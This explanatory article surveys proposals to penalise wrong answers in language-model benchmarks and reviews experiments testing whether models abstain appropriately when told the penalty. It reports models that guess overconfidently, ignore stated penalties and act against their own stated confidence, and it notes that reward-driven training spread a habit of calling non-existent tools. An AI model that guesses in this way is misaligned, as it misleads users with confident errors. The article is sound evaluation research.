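Full Fact's test has only 22 questions, which is too few to rank chatbots. Each question is worth about 4.5 percentage points, and asking it seventy times measures how stable the chatbot's answers are but not how well it would do on other subjects. AA-Omniscience has enough questions to distinguish models with similar scores, but Full Fact found problems that a larger automated test would probably miss. Full Fact's results would therefore be more useful to someone choosing a chatbot for advice on benefits or voting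 than a two-point gap on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard.

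## What did the proposals since 2025 ask evaluators to change?

AA-Omniscience deducts a point for every wrong answer, but most benchmarks that developers compete on still count only right answers. Kalai and colleagues argued in a September 2025 preprint that a few extra tests with penalties would not change this. They asked evaluators to add penalties to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, and to tell the model how large the penalty is. They developed the idea and tested it on four leading models in a 2026 *Nature* article. Ravikumar asked for a broader set of changes in a September 2026 paper.

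### Confidence targets

The preprint proposes adding a short instruction to each question. It begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scores: a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. The evaluator replaces $t$ with a number, which Kalai and colleagues call a confidence target and which is the same as the correctness threshold. (For 75%, the preprint prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* article.) A target of zero means the model should make its best guess.

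Some exams already explain the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Researchers had penalised errors in hallucination tests before, but most did not tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues give a practical reason for telling it. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but that harm depends on the question, the product and the user, so developers are unlikely to agree on a figure. If evaluators state the confidence threshold in each question, the grading is objective even when they have picked the threshold at random.

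Stating the threshold also lets one model score best at every penalty. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. Its best answer is 95% likely to be right on 40 of them, 60% likely on another 30, and 10% likely on the last 30. The table shows its expected total score under three policies.

| Questions it answers | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 59 | 41 | 59 | 18 | −64 | −310 |
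| The 70 it is surest of | 56 | 14 | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| The 40 it is surest of | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

None of these policies is best at every penalty. If a model is told the penalty, it can switch between them and score 59, 42, 32 and 20. Otherwise it has to use one policy throughout, and will lose points at some penalties.

Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model's ability to answer or abstain as the confidence threshold requires. The model doesn't have to state a probability. An evaluator can check this ability by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

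Kalai and colleagues also want these instructions added to established tests such as SWE-bench, which gives no credit for abstaining. They cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". Developers might ignore a new test too, but they already report their SWE-bench scores.

Developers could instead change how they train models. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, told IBM Think that pretraining could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction of the next token. He warned that this might make models worse in other ways, because nobody fully understands why the standard method works so well. Changing a benchmark's scoring avoids that risk, but it helps only if developers respond to the new scores.

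### The open-rubric experiment

The *Nature* article replaces confidence targets with the slightly more general idea of an "open rubric". Kalai and colleagues call a question open rubric if the test-taker can tell how the evaluator scores errors and abstentions. An accuracy test also qualifies if its instructions explain that only right answers earn credit. For thresholds above zero, the instruction now offers partial credit for abstaining. A small trial that used penalties instead of partial credit gave similar results.

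The article also reports an experiment that the preprint lacked. It tests whether a developer who looks at benchmark scores would want to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

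In February 2026, the researchers tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first asked each question on its own, without mentioning scoring, and calculated how the replies would score with and without a penalty. They then asked the questions again with the rubric stated. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the consistency check, then with it.

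| | Closed rubric, L = 0 (accuracy) | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

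With a closed rubric, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, but it also reduced their errors. The error rate is the difference between the first two columns, because a penalty of 1 deducts one point per error. It fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a method that removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors.

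With an open rubric, the check raised every score, including accuracy. Abstaining earns nothing at a penalty of zero, so there the researchers changed the method and had the model always choose the better of its two answers. That is why accuracy rose by one or two points instead of falling. A developer could do the same on a closed accuracy test, so the first and third columns don't compare the same method under two rubrics. They show that a system can gain from two answers under either rule if it knows which rule applies, though here the researchers chose the procedure for it.

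The researchers also tried penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at both, even though the question stated the rule. Each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The check improved the scores at both penalties too.

They did not set out to compare companies. They used each model's default settings, without tuning or adjusting for cost, and the check takes three calls to the model instead of one. Which OpenAI model they tested is also unclear. The article lists GPT-5, but a copy of the instructions for running the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2. Both give a total cost of $2,778.56, so they probably describe the same run. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison of each model with itself.

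### What does stating the penalty add?

When each error cost one point but the questions didn't mention scoring, the consistency check raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Per 100 questions, Gemini lost about 10 right answers and avoided about 19 wrong ones, so the check improves its score at any penalty above roughly 0.5. For the other three models, that threshold is between about 0.2 and 0.4. An evaluator who only wants developers to adopt methods like this one could deduct a point per error and leave the questions as they are.

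The better argument for open rubrics is that they separate what a model knows from how willing it is to guess. When the question stated that only right answers counted, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, and its gap behind GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4. At a penalty of 1, stating the penalty in the question moved Claude from second to last and Grok from last to second. The differences between models were small when the penalty was hidden, so their order there is weak evidence. Still, a closed test partly measures whether a model's default caution happens to match a penalty the question doesn't state.

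Stating the penalty also improved the models' scores without the consistency check. At a penalty of 1, Grok's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Grok gained about as much from the check under a closed rubric. The two gains overlapped, since adding the check under an open rubric raised Grok's score only to 0.26.

Open rubrics require more model calls. With a closed rubric, the evaluator can collect one set of answers and re-score it at any penalty, because the answers don't depend on the penalty. An open rubric needs a new set of answers for each penalty, so testing four penalties takes four times as many calls. That may be practical for short questions, but it could be a serious obstacle for long programming tasks.

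### Ravikumar's four changes

Ravikumar does not require evaluators to tell the model the penalty. He would record what each model does and publish its score across the whole range of thresholds, so that readers can look up the one that fits their own use. He also argues that changing the scoring rule isn't enough, and combines it with three other reforms:

- Evaluators should score every reply as right, wrong or an abstention.
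- They should report the abstention rate next to accuracy.
- They should give separate results for different kinds of question, including those that the model cannot answer with the tools it has.
- They should report calibration error and a proper score, such as the Brier score, for the confidence that a model expresses.

He shows that if a right answer earns more than an abstention, and an abstention earns at least as much as a wrong answer, then only the resulting threshold affects how models rank, so a sweep over thresholds covers every sensible choice of points. To show how much the threshold matters, he re-scored eight models using the original SimpleQA results. The table gives five of them, with scores in points per 100 questions and ranks among all eight.

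| | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 (5th) | −34.1 (2nd) |
| Never answering | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

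GPT-4o has the second-highest accuracy but comes sixth at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first because it answered only a quarter of the questions. Only 23% of its answers were right, compared with 47% of o1-preview's. Ravikumar includes the last row so that readers don't take first place as a recommendation, since every model would have scored higher by answering no questions.

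His approach doesn't state the penalty in the question, and o1-preview might have answered fewer questions if it had been told that an error would lose 2 points. The re-scored table is useful to someone choosing a model that will run exactly as tested, but it can't show which model would do best if told the penalty.

Reporting the abstention rate would distinguish a model that abstains on 5% of questions from one that abstains on 40% when both are right on 85% of the questions they answer.

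To report results separately by type of question, Ravikumar distinguishes two cases. The first is questions the model has no means of answering. For example, a model without a clock or web access cannot know the current time in Park Forest Village, so an evaluator can mark any answer as a mistake. The second is questions that lie beyond a particular model's knowledge. He calls identifying these an open problem and suggests grouping questions by difficulty or subject in the meantime.

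He also wants evaluators to compare abstention rates across languages and social groups. A model may rightly abstain more often on medical questions in Swahili because it is less proficient in Swahili. If it abstains more on Swahili questions that are no harder for it, speakers of that language get worse service for no good reason. The overall abstention rate can't distinguish these cases, but comparing accuracy on answered questions of similar difficulty can help.

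Ravikumar himself points out a weakness in the fourth change. A Brier score based only on the questions a model chose to answer favours models that answer only when nearly certain. In the SimpleQA results, abstention rates ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%, so the models' calibration scores would not have been comparable. Evaluators would also have to report the share of questions each model answered, or ask for a best guess and a confidence level on every question.

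Ravikumar would introduce his changes gradually. Leaderboards would first publish the new measures next to accuracy, then promote them if the rankings differed meaningfully. Kalai and colleagues think supplementary measures have little influence, and Ravikumar partly agrees, saying that earlier efforts such as HELM and AbstentionBench have not changed what leaderboards reward. But a transition period would let developers compare new results with old ones.

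### Objections to the reform

Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the *Nature* article and say that closed rubrics have the advantage of being closer to real use. The dog owner who asks about prednisone won't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could follow every stated penalty and still give confident guesses whenever a question doesn't mention one.

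Companies that build products on a model could state the threshold for their users. The preprint suggests the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, as one place to put it. I-CALM, a similar method from Zong and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and puts payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, along with instructions to be truthful and humble. This could work well for a medical or legal service, where the operator knows roughly how serious an error would be. It is less useful for a general chatbot, where one question may be about a film and the next about a drug dose.

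For general use, evaluators would also need closed tests in which the hidden penalty reflects the likely harm. A model would do well on such a test only if it could judge how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues also suggest this, but admit that assessing different harms is difficult. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. An open rubric doesn't test whether a model can judge the seriousness of an error, so evaluators should not treat a good result on one as evidence of good judgement in ordinary conversation.

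The size of an error matters as well as its subject. Overstating the number of people an elevator can carry is more dangerous than understating it, but a single penalty treats the two mistakes alike. Evaluators can state several thresholds in turn instead of choosing one for everybody. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to take the user's tolerance for error as an input. Neither approach distinguishes a harmless mistake from a dangerous one on the same question.

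Another objection is that the three outcomes leave out most of the ways people express doubt. Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that someone's birthday is 15 October and an 80% chance that it falls in autumn. At a threshold of 75%, "sometime in autumn" fits the preprint's definition of behavioural calibration, because it is the most useful response that meets the threshold. But a grader who wants the exact date would treat it as an abstention.

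Kalai and colleagues call their categories "a false trichotomy" but defend them as better than a choice between right and wrong. They also doubt that models should always state their confidence as a number, since few people would want to hear that a chatbot is "1/365 certain" of a date. For longer answers, the reinforcement learning paper tries to calibrate each claim separately, so that a model can flag the doubtful steps instead of withholding the whole response. Ravikumar limits his proposal to questions with short, definite answers, although he recognises that many errors in practice occur in long answers and conversations.

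Users may also dislike a model that abstains often. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said in the IBM Think article that a model that says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. In the *Nature* experiment, the consistency check raised abstention from about 1% to 30% for Gemini, from 7% to 44% for GPT-5 and from 4% to 49% for Grok. A company might well hesitate to release a chatbot that declined to answer nearly half the questions it was asked.

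SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower. A stated threshold also lets people ask for a guess if they want one. But none of these experiments measured whether users would accept the trade-off. If users prefer a confident guess, developers have a commercial reason to ignore a leaderboard that penalises guessing. Soule expects developers will need tools and checks on top of the model, as well as better evaluations. A model that searches when it is unsure would have less need to abstain.

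A more basic objection is that developers may not need new benchmarks. Ravikumar acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved how their models abstain through post-training, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. He conjectures that such training helps mostly where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and leaves errors where the model is confident but wrong. He would give up the claim that reform is necessary if post-training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable test of abstention.

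His evidence for that claim is weak. He relies partly on the 24% drop in abstention after reasoning training, which comes from only two pairs of models. He also cites a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about idealised systems that answer every version of a question consistently, whatever its wording. If such a system always gives an answer, it must make infinitely many errors on some classes of problem, including some in arithmetic, and only a form of "I don't know" can prevent this. Ravikumar concedes that current language models don't have this consistency, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The theorem also isn't about leaderboards, and a developer could train a model to abstain without any change in how others rank it.

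A third, more relevant piece of evidence comes from Yin and colleagues (2026), who, according to Ravikumar, found that training a model on maths problems made it more likely to call tools that didn't exist or didn't fit the task, even though the training involved no tools. The reward gave no credit for declining to answer. This supports the idea that a habit of always producing something can spread from one task to another, but the cause was the reward in training, not a leaderboard.

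### Who has adopted the proposals?

Error penalties have spread further than open rubrics. Kalai and colleagues note that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in 2026, uses a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. AA-Omniscience uses the same formula. According to Ravikumar, the FACTS leaderboard reports both models' accuracy and how often they hedge. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists right answers, errors and abstentions separately for SimpleQA, but it came out before the preprint and so can't be a response to it.

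These examples mostly add measures alongside accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues said would not be enough. Others still lead with accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3, which used it as the headline figure for SimpleQA against the wishes of the test's creators. The Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the four leaderboards they examined in June 2025, stopped updating that year, so it can no longer change.

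In September 2026, Ravikumar wrote that research on abstention had not yet reformed the dominant benchmarks. The four he names, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, date from 2019 to 2021, so they are weak evidence about the tests that developers now care about most. It is unclear whether any major leaderboard disclosed its penalties to the models by late 2026. Artificial Analysis already tells models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, so it would only need to add a sentence saying that an error loses a point.

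## Do models adjust when told the penalty for errors?

In most experiments so far, raising the stated penalty or threshold barely changed how often models abstained, and sometimes made them abstain less. A few large models did adjust, but less precisely than the rule requires.

### What following a threshold requires

Moon identifies three things a model needs to follow a stated threshold and gain from doing so. It must be able to abstain, it must compare the threshold with its estimated probability of being correct, and that estimate must be good enough to pick out the questions worth answering.

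An evaluator can't observe the estimate, but can test what follows from it. Suppose a model answers a question when the threshold is 0.9. If it is following the rule, its estimate is above 0.9. That is also above 0.5, so the model must answer the same question when the threshold is 0.5. For any two thresholds $t_1<t_2$,

$$\{\text{questions answered at }t_2\}\subseteq\{\text{questions answered at }t_1\}$$

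This gives two checks. Coverage must not rise as the threshold rises, and a model must not answer a question at a high threshold if it declined the same question at a lower one. The second check is stricter. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 40 at 0.9 passes the first check, but if it declined 10 of those 40 at 0.5, it fails the second check on those 10 questions.

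A model that answers every question, or none, can pass both checks without following the threshold. The checks also assume that changing the stated threshold doesn't change the model's estimate, and that the model's decisions aren't random. Moon reduced the randomness by having models always produce their most probable next token.

### Twelve small models and one extra line

Moon applied the checks to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 versions. He asked them 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The prompt stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, with partial credit for abstaining. In some runs he added the line described earlier, which limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows abstention rates averaged over the 12 versions, as well as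 rates for the final versions of two of these models and for two other open models.

| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3, rule only | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| OLMo 3, with the extra line | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3, rule only | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
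| Tulu 3, with the extra line | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B, with the extra line | 30% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the extra line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only one threshold and saw 91% abstention could easily conclude that the models were following a strict rule.

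Without the line, the models failed both checks. Abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, when it should have risen. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the average model made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of the questions, and the worst model did so on 40%.

With the line, abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because abstention didn't rise without the line either. Four other models had more room, abstaining on between 38% and 66% of the questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

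The models' decisions were also much more consistent with the line, with at most 7.6% of any model's questions failing the second check. These models may have been following the rule while estimating that almost every answer they could give was less than 50% likely to be right. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions consistently with such estimates, and it got 32% of those right when forced to answer. Such low estimates were justified on average, but a model with better estimates for individual questions would have found many worth answering.

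Moon showed this by making the decision outside the models. He took the answer each model gave when told never to abstain, measured P(True), and converted it into a probability using the results on other questions from the same set. The answer counted only if this probability was above the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered, model decides with the extra line | Right, of those answered | Answered, external threshold | Right, of those answered |
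|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external rule clearly scored higher at 0.5, mostly because it answered more questions. At 0.75 the difference was too small to show which method was better, and at 0.9 neither scored much higher than never answering. Coverage under the external rule necessarily falls as the threshold rises, so that column gives no information about the models. The rule also needs labelled questions like those in the test, since the correction didn't carry over from TriviaQA to PopQA.

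Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the abstention rate was 20% with the rule alone, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of it, and 24% with a version that stated the penalty in points.

### Giving the model the probability

These results could mean that the models had no usable estimate to compare with the threshold. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct (70%, for example), stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. He used 50 questions, seven probabilities and three thresholds, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "give".

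At a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. At 95% it should give the answer in both cases, and at 20% it should abstain in both. Moon's measure uses the drop in the probability of giving the answer when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It takes the drop in cases where the rule requires a change and subtracts the drop in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

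The 12 models averaged 0.037. A gradual response to the threshold scores less than a sharp one, so a model can score well below 1 and still roughly follow the threshold. But even a very gradual response around the right thresholds would score about 0.22.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own P(True) about as heavily as the probability they were given, so for them the test doesn't fully separate a poor estimate from a failure to apply the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the given probability but still barely responded to the threshold.

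When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182. The three Tulu 3 versions rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. So some of these models can compare two percentages, at least roughly, but mostly fail to do so when the prompt also includes a question and answer.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

Small open models might be too weak for this task. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 frontier models on GSM8K's maths word problems, the medical exam MedQA and the science test GPQA. They told the models to maximise their expected score, and that they could abstain but would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At these penalties, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 50%, 83%, 96% or 99% respectively.

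The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much with the penalty. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time breaks even at a penalty of 9 and loses an average of 9.1 points per question at a penalty of 100. Models tuned for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the others, and some became less accurate at higher penalties.

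Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none. Their prompting test shows that these instructions failed, but not that training was the reason or that no other instructions would work. They go on to change the training, which the next section covers.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a similar test, called RiskEval, and also asked for the model's confidence. An evaluator can then check whether each decision to answer or abstain was the right one given the stated confidence. The researchers tested ten models on GSM8K, the hardest set of GPQA questions and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with penalties of up to 100. On HLE, the abstention rate stayed roughly flat as the penalty rose. Stated confidence stayed flat too, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an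 answer is right.

The table gives results for five models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, where a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The researchers divided each score by one plus the penalty so that high penalties wouldn't dominate the average. A model that never answers scores zero. For the last column, the researchers ignored each model's decisions about whether to answer and applied the right threshold to its stated confidence.

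| | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Score from the model's decisions | Score from its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

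GPT-5 nano is the clearest example of a model failing to act on its own confidence. Its confidence averaged about 51%, so it should have declined to answer nearly every question, but its decisions matched its confidence less than a fifth of the time.

Wang and colleagues say that models often know their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The HLE results only weakly support the first part of that claim. The ten models had expected calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85, and all ten scored below zero even when the researchers applied the confidence threshold for them. GPT-5 nano came close to zero, probably because its low confidence ruled out almost every answer rather than because it identified the right ones. The GPQA results support the claim better. Averaged over all penalties, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 0.16 to 0.26 when the researchers used its stated confidence to decide whether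 it should answer, and all ten models improved.

The instructions may also have discouraged abstaining. After listing the points for each outcome, they included the line "provide your best answer in your own words". The researchers also tried a version with an instruction to abstain if not confident enough, which made almost no difference. Both versions included the request for a best answer, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of that phrase.

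### When no estimate is needed

Under some scoring rules, a model can't gain anything by answering, however sure it is. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025; not the group that devised BAS) gave such rules to six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose a point, and that a right answer or declining would earn nothing. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the questions on GPQA.

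The researchers then removed the question and described only a gamble among four boxes, with the same payoffs as before, in 100 wordings. The same models declined the gamble 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently reason about the payoffs, but mostly didn't when they also had a science problem to solve. Moon's models showed the same pattern when he removed the question.

The main experiment used four payoffs on MedQA, GPQA and MMLU. In the two high-risk payoffs, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 8 or 4, so the thresholds were 89% and 80%. In the other two, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong answer lost 1, so the thresholds were 20% and 11%. A model should never decline under these last two, because every question had four options and one right answer, which gives the most likely option at least a 25% chance of being right.

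Telling the models the payoffs helped only slightly when the penalty for errors was large. On GPQA, with a loss of 8 points per error, the average score per question rose from −3.66 to −3.47. Setting out the steps in one prompt raised it only to −3.43, but splitting the task into three separate calls raised it to −1.31. The model answered the question in the first call, estimated its confidence in the second, and weighed the payoffs in the third.

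Splitting the task helped some models more than others. GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose only from −4.51 to −3.13. Two reasoning models also improved, DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23 and o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52, so reasoning before answering wasn't a substitute for separate steps. Even with the task split, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better on GPQA by never answering.

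When the penalty for errors was low, splitting the task lowered the average score because the models declined questions they should have attempted. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering the option to decline in such cases. This is sensible for a product, but a test without that option can't show whether the model would have used it properly.

*Good Memory Has ECC* (Berman and Deng, 2026) found a similar lack of response in models that process images as well as text. Each model received a long sequence of numbers, a synthetic video or a real video, and then had to say whether a short sequence or event had appeared in it. Under one set of payoffs, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1. Under the other, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, which raised the threshold from 25% to 80%.

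Since the answer is yes or no, a model should answer every question under the first payoff. Under the second, it should decline whenever it is less than 80% sure, which should happen often on the synthetic videos, where most models did no better than chance. The share of questions answered barely changed between the two payoffs, and many models declined more often under the first than under the second.

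Berman and Deng distinguish responsiveness, the fall in coverage as the penalty for errors rises, from selectivity, the difference in accuracy between the questions a model still answers and those it drops. Responsiveness was close to zero, but most models showed some selectivity. The few questions they dropped under the harsher scoring rule were generally ones they had got wrong under the milder one. When both sets of answers were marked by the harsher rule, most models therefore scored slightly higher if they had been told that rule than if they had been told the milder one, although many still scored below zero.

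### Rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors

I-CALM, the prompting method from Zong and colleagues, states a reward for abstaining as well as a penalty for errors. The researchers also made the model guess after each abstention, which shows how many wrong and right answers it had withheld.

They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA with extreme payoffs. The fourth column, calculated from the payoffs, shows the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected payoff than not answering.

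| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Answer if more likely than | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold changed almost nothing, though it should have made the model far more cautious. The same increase in the reward for abstaining had a large effect. Zong and colleagues conclude that selective answering is much more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the other two payoffs.

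But GPT-5 mini didn't follow the reward accurately either. When abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, even a model that is certain of its answer should abstain. GPT-5 mini still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right. When a right answer earned 100 points, it should have attempted nearly every question, yet it abstained on 40% of those it would have got wrong. It seems to have responded to a large reward by being careful, without working out what the payoffs implied.

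Other parts of the prompt had effects just as large. With no payoffs, telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced coverage (the share of questions answered) from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, from nearly 100% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions under the full I-CALM prompt, but only 25% when the prompt kept the same payoffs and no longer asked for its confidence.

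### Does size, wording or the task explain the differences?

Some large models do adjust to a stated confidence threshold. In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give it only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, as did the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested.

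The adjustment was far from exact. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in that study when the threshold was 10%. It shouldn't have abstained at all, because the questions had four options and a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

Model size explains part of the difference. When Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording on a similar set of SimpleQA questions, none of his four final models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, while the frontier models had. Larger models also did better in three families when he supplied the probability. But models of the same size differed too. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on his measure, while Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31. When these two judged their own answers, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points respectively. Size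 also can't explain why the frontier models hardly reacted in the tests with penalties of up to 100.

Wording may better explain why large models responded in some studies and not others. The two studies in which they responded stated the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Berman and Deng gave only points, so the models had to work out the threshold. GPT-5 mini was tested in both RiskEval and the I-CALM experiments, and it ignored the size of the penalty in both. In I-CALM it did respond to a reward for abstaining, which RiskEval didn't offer. However, Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that replaced partial credit with penalties. Even stating the threshold and the reward made no difference for Moon's models.

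The tasks also differed. The large models that adjusted to the penalty were answering short factual questions, while most of those that didn't were solving maths or science problems, taking medical exams or recalling a long sequence. Developers may have trained models more to decline questions about unfamiliar facts than to give up on problems. That would fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining questions about unknown names, and the finding that models can follow payoffs when they have no problem to solve.

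None of these studies gave the same large models both kinds of task with identical instructions, so their results don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of task. Among large models, either effect seems more likely than size to explain the disagreement. A small experiment could test this directly by giving one model SimpleQA and GPQA questions, with the rule stated as a threshold in one run and as a penalty in another, and comparing all four combinations.

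### What to report besides the abstention rate

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers, because a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 0.75, well above the score for never answering. But it abstained on 40% of the questions at 0.5 and 37% at 0.9, so its good score came from a nearly constant abstention rate that happened to suit the 0.75 threshold.

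In practice, a report on a test with a stated threshold or penalty should include:

- The exact prompt, and abstention rates both without any rule and with an offer to abstain but no threshold. Without these, readers can't tell how much of the abstention comes from the offer.
- Coverage at several thresholds, and the share of questions that the model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one.
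- A forced answer to every question the model declined. The evaluator can then count the errors and right answers it withheld, and compare its choices with those of a simple confidence cutoff at the same coverage.
- The score at each threshold next to the always-abstain baseline.
- Results for at least one paraphrase of the rule. If a paraphrase moves abstention by 25 points, as it did in Moon's experiment, a difference of five points between two models means little.
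- The method for deciding what counts as an abstention, since some of Moon's findings changed when he used a different one.

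## What happens when calibration becomes a training target?

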